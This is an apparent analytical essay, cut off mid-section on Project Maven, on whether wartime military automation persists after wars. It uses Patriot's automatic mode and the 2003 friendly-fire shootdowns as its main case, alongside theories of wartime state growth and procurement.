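# What Happens to Wartime Military Automation After the War

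## What can be kept or undone when a war ends

Military automation is the use of machines for work that soldiers, sailors and air crews once did themselves, such as watching the sky, aiming a gun or choosing which incoming missile to shoot at first. Wars tend to speed it up because attacks arrive faster than people can react, trained crews run short, and governments take risks they would refuse in peacetime. When the fighting stops, much of that pressure goes, but the machines remain, along with the orders that put them to work and the units that run them. Governments and commanders may then keep these arrangements, make them permanent, cut them back, or drop them and return to them years later. If they decide nothing, the wartime arrangements continue. The victors of 1945 faced this choice, as did the US forces that left Vietnam, and Ukraine and Russia will face it over their drones.

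### Approving a shot and vetoing one

In a missile battery that guards an air base, the radar picks up an object, and the computer classifies it as a hostile missile and works out which launcher should fire. Each of these steps is *automation*, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan defined as control by devices that take the place of human "organs of observation, decision, or effort". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for US Army air defenders, presents his definition and his ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from the operator doing everything to the computer doing everything and ignoring the operator. Sheridan argued that nearly all real systems lie in between.

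On level five of his scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. On level six, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The radar, missiles and crew can be identical in both cases, but if the crew do nothing because they are confused, busy or looking at another screen, the missile launches only on level six. The *operating mode* is the setting that determines what the machine does unless a person acts.

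Which setting is safer depends on how many of the objects that the computer flags are real threats. Suppose that in wartime nine out of ten are enemy missiles. A crew that freezes on the approval setting will probably lose part of the base, while a crew that freezes on the veto setting will probably get the right result by accident. A year after the war, nearly every flagged object is an airliner or a friendly jet, and if the crew freezes on the veto setting, the people on board are killed. The wartime setting is then no longer justified, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

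*Autonomy* is narrower than automation and refers to the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human direction at the time. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" weapon counts as autonomous, but a person can intervene to stop it. By these definitions, the battery is semi-autonomous on the approval setting and becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when somebody turns the switch. Commentators often describe roughly the same distinction as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop".

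US officials frequently cite a rule that a human must be in the loop. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy contains no such rule. The standard in the directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the Department exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attack. That exemption depends on the weapon's task, and the country need not be at war. So somebody has to order the battery back to the approval setting when a war ends, since the directive alone will not do it. (The White House has since told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the categories may shift.)

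On either setting, approval or veto, a machine tracks the target and calculates the intercept, which the crew once did by hand. The crew watch and intervene if they think it has gone wrong, which engineers call *supervisory control*. Hawley and colleagues describe two recurring problems with this work: operators lose track of what is happening around them, and their skills decay. The veto setting adds another problem, because the supervisor has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which examined a proposal to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and have air traffic controllers manage only the exceptions. If a missile crew veto early, they have little evidence and may let a real missile through, but if they wait, the launch may already have happened. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*,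 NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, prefers approval to veto because people who supervise a machine tend to make as little mental effort as they can and to assume that the machine analyses better than they do. Having to approve keeps them engaged. The centre makes an exception for cases with almost no time to react, which are the cases a wartime battery exists to handle.

The crew also need permission to shoot. *Engagement authority* is the right to order fire on a particular target. A regional headquarters can keep that right and assign every target, or it can pass the right down to the battery and step in only occasionally, for example when two batteries are about to fire at the same aircraft. Permission passed down this way, to a junior officer or a machine, is *delegated authority*. The choice between approving and vetoing therefore arises both between the computer and the crew and between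 the crew and their headquarters, and a war can loosen control at both points.

### Four layers of a wartime change

A wartime change can persist in four layers. The *equipment* is the radar, launcher and software. The *operating mode* is the setting crews use to run it. *Authority* is the laws, orders and approvals that permit its use and determine who may decide to fire. The *organization* is the units, posts, schools and budgets that keep it running, and the skills of their people. Those skills include any manual fallback (the ability to do the job without the machine).

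Some weapons on sale today can already be used with less autonomy than their equipment allows. The US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in the law and policy journal Just Security. This is the company's own account, but it is easy to believe, because software that can fire by itself can also be set to require an operator's approval.

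Authority also changes on its own schedule. The Department of Defense allows its deputy secretary to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, and the paragraph on waivers sets no expiry date for them. By contrast, a more recent memorandum, which Pentagon head Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the supply of weapons against drones, provides for interim and time-limited approvals. These let operators use a system while officials finish the paperwork. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an article in the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, reports that under the memorandum, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. These requirements resemble the four categories used here, but they apply to the start of an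 arrangement instead of its end.

An invented case shows why the division matters after a war. A small country defends its main port with one battery. Before the war, twelve people run the battery and plot targets by hand, and the national headquarters approves every shot. During the war, the country buys a fire-control computer and puts it on the veto setting, which gives people ten seconds to object. Headquarters can't keep up, so it gives the battery's captain the authority to engage. The army needs soldiers elsewhere, so it cuts the crew to five and closes the course that taught manual plotting. After the war, the defense minister orders the battery back to the approval setting.

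The minister has reversed the operating mode, but the computer remains. The captain still holds engagement authority because the order that granted it had no end date and nobody has thought to cancel it. The crew is still five people, none of whom can plot a target by hand. In exercises they now press a button before each launch, but they cannot independently check what the computer tells them, and if they behave as the NATO centre expects, they will mostly press it. An inspector who checked only the operating mode would conclude that the wartime arrangement was over, even though it is still in force in the duty roster. The roster would take far longer to put right than the operating mode.

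### Four outcomes, and what would count as evidence

The possible outcomes for a layer after the war are of four kinds. The same arrangement can go through several of them in turn, and its layers can have different outcomes at the same time.

| Outcome | Meaning | What an observer would need to see | What would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | The wartime arrangement stays in use after the fighting ends | Crews still stand watch on the veto setting, or the captain still decides on engagements | The computer sits in a depot with no crew |
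| Institutionalization | A retained arrangement gains a permanent budget, unit, doctrine or legal basis | A budget line for future years, a standing unit, a manual, a statute | A speech, or a task force with an end date |
| Rollback | A government or commander withdraws, restricts or dismantles the arrangement | A cancelled authority, a disbanded unit, or a restored approval setting that crews actually use | A new name for the same practice |
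| Revival | An abandoned arrangement, or its technology, returns to use later | A documented gap, followed by a return | Steady use that outsiders have only just noticed |

Institutionalization is the easiest of these to announce but takes the longest to confirm. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth said that the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon seldom creates commands; the last was Space Command in 2019, as The Straits Times noted in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A standing command would normally belong in the second row of the table, but whether this one does will depend on the staff and money it receives.

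### Ratchet or demobilization

People who think about these outcomes tend to start from one of two expectations. The first is the ratchet view, which holds that war increases automation and the powers that go with it, peace only partly reverses the increase, and the next emergency starts from a higher level than the last one did. Its supporters point to habit, laws that nobody repeals, and organizations whose budgets depend on the new arrangement.

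According to the demobilization view, the enemy, the emergency money and the conscripts are all gone soon after a war ends, and so are the machines that need crews, spare parts and continued political support. Both views can be right about the same country if it scraps the guns but keeps the emergency powers in law.

Air defense gives the ratchet view some support. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defense systems from around the world and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over one task after another. They argue that governments never openly adopted this as a policy, but that each step made a smaller human role look normal until it became an unspoken norm. Bode and Watts favour new international law on autonomous weapons, which may have influenced their reading, but the drift they describe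 agrees with what the US Army's own researchers wrote in 2005. Because the catalogue covers decades of wartime and peacetime development together, it can't show how much of the change began in war or how much peace might have reversed.

Research on how armed forces reform after wars fits neither view neatly. Pedro Accorsi's *A “See You Soon” To Arms* (2023) compares Egypt and Israel after the Six-Day War of 1967. After its heavy defeat, Egypt reformed its intelligence, its chains of command and its civilian control of the military. Israel made no significant reforms after its victory, despite reports of failures in intelligence and readiness. When the two fought again in 1973, Egypt did much better and Israel repeated several of its mistakes. After Vietnam, the US Army decided not to fight guerrillas in future and left counterinsurgency out of its training and doctrine for decades, which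 badly hurt its performance in Afghanistan and Iraq. In the same period, the United States ended conscription and built an effective professional force.

Accorsi's explanation is that the public holds politicians responsible for starting a war and soldiers responsible for how they fought it, and whichever group gets more credit runs the reforms. He tested this on wars between states since 1935 and found that blame and praise correlate with the degree of civilian participation. His study doesn't cover machines, and its result concerns who leads reforms rather than what survives them. Still, the Vietnam case is evidence against the idea that militaries always keep what they gain in wartime, because an army chose to discard a skill it had learned in a long war. The case also suggests checking, wherever a wartime system survives or disappears, whether the service that owned the system also judged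 it.

### Why counting cases does not settle it

Any list of wartime systems is likely to omit those that were quietly dropped, which makes it hard to choose between the two views by counting how many systems survived. A system that stayed in service for forty years has veterans, manuals, museum pieces and a literature, while one that an army scrapped within months may have left only a line in an inventory. Some reversals are well known, particularly those that took a treaty or a public campaign. Researchers can add to the problem by choosing cases for other good reasons. The four air defense systems that Bode and Watts examined most closely had all been involved in the shooting down of civilian or friendly aircraft. Such cases are useful for showing how human control fails, but not for estimating how often a wartime setting outlasts its war. Accorsi avoids part of the difficulty by starting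 from a list of wars, so that wars with no reforms after them are also counted. Doing the same for automation would require a list of every automatic device in service on the last day of each war, which would be very hard to draw up for most wars.

It can be hard to say when a war ended. The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953 under an armistice, without a peace treaty, so a gun battery still on alert there in 1960 could be seen either as left over from a finished war or as part of one that was still unresolved. Other wars fade gradually into raids and patrols. It helps to count from the date when the fighting that justified the arrangement stopped, to record the legal end of the war separately, and to check the arrangement more than once, because a rollback can be reversed. An observer of the US Army in 1990 would have concluded that it had finished giving up counterinsurgency, but fifteen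 years later the Army needed it again. Long delays also make the cause of a change harder to identify, since a device that leaves service twelve years after a war may have been retired only because it wore out.

Only six years separated the wars of 1967 and 1973, and an army that kept a system through those years may have done so out of habit or as sensible preparation for another war, which look the same from outside. The best evidence comes from any period between the end of the old threat and the appearance of a new one. If crews kept the veto setting through such a period, it outlasted the reason for it. If they dropped it and restored it when a new threat arrived, they revived it. Where there was no such period, records from the time may still help, because a commander who asks for money to keep a system has to give a reason, and that reason may differ from the original one.

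## How an emergency setting became the normal one: the Patriot missile system

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has two engagement modes that match the approval and veto settings of the invented port battery. The Army advised its crews against the veto setting in 1984, relied on it in 1991 and was still using it in 2003, when Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Much of the inside account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who started work on Patriot in the late 1970s. He isn't a neutral witness, since he warned the Army about the veto setting in 1992, without success. But the British and American inquiries into the shootdowns criticized many of the same habits he criticized.

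A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control van with a crew of two. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) divides an engagement into four stages. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Second, the crew and computer work out whether it is hostile, partly by sending a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Third, the crew must approve the decision to fire in *semi-automatic* mode, but can only veto it in *automatic* mode. Fourth, the missile flies to its target, and an operator can still abort it on the way.

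### A mode left over from nuclear defense

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, its predecessor. The automatic mode was a much bigger jump. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, the first operational US system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once somebody gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran nearly the whole battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that had to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There was little at that altitude except warheads, and a mistaken launch would have done very little harm compared with a failure to launch when one was needed.

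Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in airspace that also contains friendly jets, airliners, drones and cruise missiles. Some of these will be off course or fail to respond when the battery queries them, and rules written for clear cases handle such objects badly. Engineers call this weakness *brittleness*. A person with enough time and knowledge can sometimes resolve an unusual case, but in automatic mode crews could do little except let the sequence run or stop it.

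Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode anyway. In early studies, Hawley argued against using it for ordinary air attacks, and when the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it. The mode stayed in the equipment because its logic was already available from Safeguard and because a large Cold War attack might require it. For seven years, units had the mode but were not permitted to use it. It was therefore ready when an emergency came, although the Army first had to upgrade Patriot, starting in 1988, so that it could hit short-range ballistic missiles.

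### What the Army learned from the Scuds

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scuds, crude ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to calculate the intercept themselves, and Hawley says the semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help, so they switched to automatic. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, which reviews the war, also says that soldiers in Patriot units had no part in the decision to fire. It adds, as Hawley does not, that the units later revised their procedures and switched to a manual mode in which operators decided. So at least some crews were making the decision themselves again before the Army as a whole settled on automatic mode.

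Patriots began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the Kuwait theater. The soldiers involved believed the missiles were real, and one wartime Army document recorded a false alarm near Dhahran that day as the interception of a Scud. The Los Angeles Times article *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* also reported a Saudi statement that two Patriots at Riyadh had gone off accidentally because of a technical error. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft during the Gulf War, but no Patriot hit one.

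The real successes were in dispute too. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that the true figure was no more than four out of 47. By then, Hawley says, the Army had come home very pleased with Patriot. It kept to the automatic mode, he says, while reducing both the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. He set out his objections in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the officers and developers he spoke to. The 2005 primer that supplied Sheridan's scale of automation grew out of that paper. After the shootdowns, he saw a copy of the 1992 paper on the desk of an Army investigator, who told him it had predicted everything that happened.

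In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley places the turning point in 1991, when crews switched the system to automatic mode. His paper from ten years before the book, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), describes a slower change, in which each upgrade gave the computer a little more to do and the crew's job shifted from operating the system to supervising it. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting weapons to the people who use them.) Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers and testers tended to treat the human problems as training issues to be fixed later, and most never were. Hawley includes his own profession in the blame, which makes his account more credible. The two versions can both be true if the war gave the Army a reason to trust automatic mode while engineers were making it steadily harder to do without.

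Iraq still had ballistic missiles in 2003, so an Army planner could defend the automatic mode as preparation for them. This makes it hard to tell from the twelve years between the wars whether the setting outlasted its purpose. It is harder to justify the cuts in training by that threat, because the threat was also a reason to have better crews.

### The Tornado and the Hornet

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

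The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists a chain of causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types in the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that a machine was acting alone.

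The investigators did not state which engagement mode was on, but they describe the crew deciding to launch, with about a minute to do so. The Army had trained these soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Semi-automatic mode, which required the crew's approval to fire, did not prevent the launch if it was on, and probably would not have prevented it if it was off. The Tornado shootdown is therefore better evidence of how years of trust had affected crews than of the effect of the engagement mode.

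The switch matters much more in the case of the Hornet. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the batteries on automatic but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could track and classify as before without shooting. In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director, who ran the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But only the standby status was preventing them from firing, and when the launchers were made ready, the first one available fired.

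The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Under the new safeguard, an order to prepare to fire had the same effect as an order to fire. Anyone who forgot that the batteries were on automatic, or had never known, could launch a missile when they meant only to get ready. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic would have kept the two steps separate. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft.

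Other critics put more of the blame on the hardware. The physicist Theodore Postol told MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had probably picked up each other's radar signals and produced false targets. He said something was also wrong with the interceptors' homing, since they had made large course corrections to reach the jets. Crews seem to have been familiar with phantom tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, describes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how operators saw apparent ballistic missiles that were sometimes friendly aircraft and sometimes nothing. The mode still matters, because the less reliable the tracks are, the more a battery needs someone to question them before it fires.

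### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's error rate is therefore 18 percent. (Riggs's story comes with a different count, three friendly targets in twelve uses, which the official inquiries do not support. They do list a third friendly-fire incident, but in that one a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.)

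The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the same engagements and called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. Eight of the intercepts succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. As for the two aircraft, the board pointed out that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units. There were therefore millions of opportunities for a friendly aircraft to be misidentified, so even a very rare fault could kill somebody.

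These findings don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A pilot's chance of being shot down by a Patriot on a given flight was about one in 20,000. A commander choosing the mode has more use for the share of launches that are mistakes, which in 2003 was nearly one in five. As with the invented battery, that share depends on how many real missiles arrive. If Iraq had fired 200 instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about one percent of all launches. The board made a similar point, noting that the Army had run Patriot on a "largely automatic" protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, when in thirty days the system faced nine missiles and roughly 4,000 times as many friendly flights.

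The board gave the automatic mode less weight than Hawley did. Of the three shortfalls it identified, two lay mostly outside Patriot. IFF performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The major air defense systems also shared much less data than planners assumed, which could leave a battery nearly alone. A crew in semi-automatic mode would have lacked the same information. The third shortfall was Patriot's own operating philosophy, and here the board's remedy was close to Hawley's. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to make it possible.

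### Whether a crew has time to approve

Defenders of the automatic mode reply that a ballistic missile leaves no time for anyone to approve the shot. Hawley accepts much of this. He considers the intercept itself too fast and complex for people to handle, and warns that in a massed attack, operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed and let missiles through.

The Army applied the argument to far more situations than it covers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were facing an anti-radiation missile, and by the British account they had about a minute to act. In 2007 Hawley put the time at under ten seconds, but the British figure probably deserves more weight because the British board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The board also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its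 path changed if the crew had waited, so the problem in that case was that the crew fired too soon. Iraq also didn't launch anything close to a massed attack, since it fired only nine missiles in a month.

Approval also takes less time than the reply implies, because the computer can do all the calculations and then wait for a person to approve the intercept. The Patriot units that switched to manual firing after their false alarms in 1991 evidently thought this was practical. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that they switched while Scuds were still falling.

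Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, count a firing decision as under human control only if it comes from conscious thought about the situation, not from acquiescence in the system's recommendation. A quick approval may not meet that standard. A crew that sees only the computer's symbol has little to think about, whether it has ten seconds or sixty. The Patriot crew did check the Tornado by IFF, the only check available to them, but the result misled them. Links to other radars, loaded codes and safe corridors for returning aircraft would have given them better information. The short time for decisions is a good reason to keep an automatic mode for massed ballistic attacks, but a poor reason to leave it on when many friendly aircraft are flying.

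### What the services took back

The quickest change after the Hornet was shot down was to the authority to fire. Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controllers authorized each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the order left Patriot unable to do its job. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Luckily, Iraq fired none for it to stop, so the coalition never learned how much the restriction would have weakened its defenses.

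The Air Force imposed this rollback, though the Army owned the missiles, which fits the suspicion that owners judge their own systems leniently. The Army had kept its habit of using Patriot's automatic mode through twelve years without a war. The Air Force intervened in the middle of the next war because of two shootdowns within weeks.

The operating mode took longer to change. Some units routinely kept their launchers on standby, the same arrangement that had failed with the Hornet. The Army then replaced this practice with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated operation. The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a shot. It tested a larger fire coordination center at battalion level, on the view that two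 people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

The content of training changed, but its length hardly did. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classifications, which meant accepting that Patriot could be wrong. Hawley considers this acceptance perhaps the most important change. But when a unit prepared to test new software in 2005 and 2006, it completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still far too common in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the standard provided. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, reached the same conclusion about a later test.

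Hawley's team built a demonstration course around repeated practice on hard cases with feedback, and it went well. Units could afterwards get the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. The job also takes several years to learn, and the personnel system moved people on before they had become competent. These problems undermine the restored approval step. Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automated one in practice, whatever mode it is set to. By 2017 the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly twenty years, but nobody had defined it clearly, and in his experience simply having someone at the console was often enough to satisfy it.

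Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for any Patriot shot. Patriot also still had its automatic mode. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, the rollback of authority was still in effect, but the organization meant to make human control real had changed much less. Rules of engagement are usually secret, so it cannot safely be assumed that the 2017 arrangement survived into the 2026 war with Iran. That war brought the mix of missiles and aircraft that the Defense Science Board had expected in future conflicts.

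### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of that war, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) but did not specify the weapon. Kuwait owns Patriots, which made the comparison with 2003 tempting. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) claimed a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but offered no evidence for it.

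Most of the reporting on the loss of the three US F-15Es points to a fighter pilot. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, noted that ground-based weapons were no longer the main explanation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the US Congressional Research Service in September counted the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, which does not establish the cause. The account of the Kuwaiti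 jet rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, a pilot fired the missiles. In any case, nobody has documented that automated engagement played a part, so the incident is not evidence about Patriot's automatic mode.

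## Budgets, bureaucracies and manpower shortages

After the Gulf War, the US Army kept Patriot's automatic mode but reduced training for the crews who supervised it. Both decisions make sense on a peacetime budget, because a computer the Army already owns costs little to run, while a trained crew costs money every year. Since the 1960s, economists have studied the broader question of why governments that grow during a war seldom return to their old size.

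### Displacement and the ratchet

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, set out to explain why British government spending had risen from 9 percent of gross national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. Most of the rise came in jumps, as spending peaked in each world war and then settled above its prewar level.

Peacock and Wiseman argued that in settled times voters have a fairly fixed idea of how much tax is tolerable, which limits what a government can spend. In a major war people accept taxes they would once have refused, and they go on paying them afterwards because it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there". They called this the *displacement effect*. They also described an *inspection effect*, in which war draws attention to problems that governments had overlooked. For example, wartime bombing forced the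 British state to replace voluntary hospital services, which helped to bring about the National Health Service.

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out a version of the ratchet view in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He focuses more on a government's powers, such as drafting soldiers instead of hiring them, than on its spending. He argues that these powers remain greater after a crisis than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Besides the agencies and laws that survive, he stresses that people who have lived through the emergency come to accept things they would previously have opposed.

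Under the displacement theory, a wartime machine should stay in service as long as the extra revenue lasts and reaches the armed forces. Under the ratchet theory, it could survive even a sharp fall in the defense budget, because the office that runs it and the rules that permit it would still exist.

The British record after 1918 fits poorly with the idea that displacement protects military programs. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, a chapter of the same book, Peacock and Wiseman separate defense from other spending. The figures below are in pounds per head at 1900 prices.

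| | 1910 | 1920 | 1928 | 1938 | 1950 | 1955 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | 1.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Other spending, without war debt, war pensions and war damage payments | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 15.3 |

By 1928 Britain was spending less per person on defense than it had in 1910, and nearly three-quarters more on civilian items. The wartime taxes had stayed, but a smaller share of them went to the armed forces. Defense spending rose again when Britain rearmed against Germany, and was high in the 1950s because of the Cold War. In 1920, therefore, a British officer who wanted to keep a wartime system couldn't count on the displacement effect to pay for it.

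American forces have had similar experiences. Mary Manjikian's *Do Fewer Resources Mean Less Influence?* (2015), a study for the U.S. Army War College, finds that the US military became smaller and poorer after every recent war, whether the country won or not. The cuts affected training, research and maintenance as well as troop numbers.

Statistical tests of the displacement effect have given mixed results. In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) found four breaks in the ratio of government spending to national output in British data going back to 1836, but only two coincided with major upheavals. For the United States, *Measuring the Effect of Structural Change on Long-Term Public Expenditure Growth* found a significant difference between 1929–45 and 1946–81. The theory predicts this, but the first period also contains the Depression and the second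 contains most of the Cold War, so the test can't isolate the effect of the Second World War. The textbook *Public Expenditure*, drawing on work by Richard Musgrave, describes the effect as brief in Britain and West Germany and weaker in the United States.

Bryan Caplan's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection to Higgs that much of the growth in government would have happened anyway. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Higgs replies, in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological and do not appear in spending data. He points to the closely connected officials who influenced US foreign and defense policy for decades after the Second World War. This is a fair point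 about the limits of statistics, but it makes his theory hard to refute. The problem is smaller for a particular machine, because an observer can check whether its office, posts and budget still exist.

Budget cuts can even help an automated system survive. Manjikian lists the search for cheaper technologies, developed during the fighting, to replace conventional forces as one of the themes that recur after wars. Charles Hitch, an adviser to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s, worried that planners might choose a new technology because of its price and then adjust their strategy to fit. A finance ministry that wants fewer soldiers may therefore be willing to keep the devices that replaced them, so the size of the defense budget is a poor guide to what will happen to an automated system.

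### From an urgent purchase to a budget line

US forces normally buy equipment through a slow process that begins with a formal statement of what a service needs. In wartime, they can also use a faster one. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, a soldier with a tactical problem could ask an Army office called the Rapid Equipping Force for a solution by filling in a ten-question form. The office could approve urgent requests itself and aimed to deliver within 180 days, according to *Army to discontinue AWG, REF efforts next year* (Suits, 2020).

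A device fielded this quickly arrives without a long-term budget, and somebody has to pay for spare parts, software updates and trainers once the emergency money stops. By then a headquarters has put someone in charge of it, instructors teach it, and officers may owe their promotions to it. If the service creates a specialty for these people, with its own school, they have a professional reason to argue for the device in peacetime. Higgs's postwar officials are a more powerful example of this.

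The manufacturer also has a reason to want the buying to continue, and so do members of Congress if the work is in their districts. Manjikian lists legislators who may put too much weight on their constituents' interests among the many influences on postwar defense policy. Contracts also become easier to renew. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril, which sells the Altius drone, one enterprise contract to replace more than 120 separate purchases across the department (U.S. Army, 2026). The Army's stated aims of cutting costs and speeding up delivery are reasonable, but an official who wants to stop buying must now give up a standing arrangement instead of letting one small purchase lapse.

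Some of the contracting rules have a similar history. President Roosevelt declared a national emergency in September 1939, and in June 1940 Congress allowed the Navy secretary to negotiate contracts for ships and aircraft without competitive bids. In *Providing the Means of War*, the historian Shannon Brown (2005) calls negotiated contracting a hallmark of modern acquisition. He traces it to a more limited 1926 law, so the emergency expanded an existing power.

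The last step is to become a *program of record*, a US defense program with its own line in the budget and planned funding for future years. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the latest Pentagon request at $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, which Congress approves each year, and $350 billion in mandatory funding, which other laws provide. The request includes $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development and testing. These totals cover weapons and equipment of every kind, not just autonomous systems.

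Emergency and regular funding can also overlap. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials told Congress a separate request for the war with Iran might include weapons already in the 2027 budget. A program that fails to get money from one bill may get it from the other, which makes it harder to tell which purchases the war caused.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 with the narrow task of developing software to find objects in drone video. The United States was fighting the Islamic State group, and its drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. A year later, the project had delivered half a dozen capabilities, and commands in Africa and the Middle East were using its video-analysis algorithms, according to Defense Daily.

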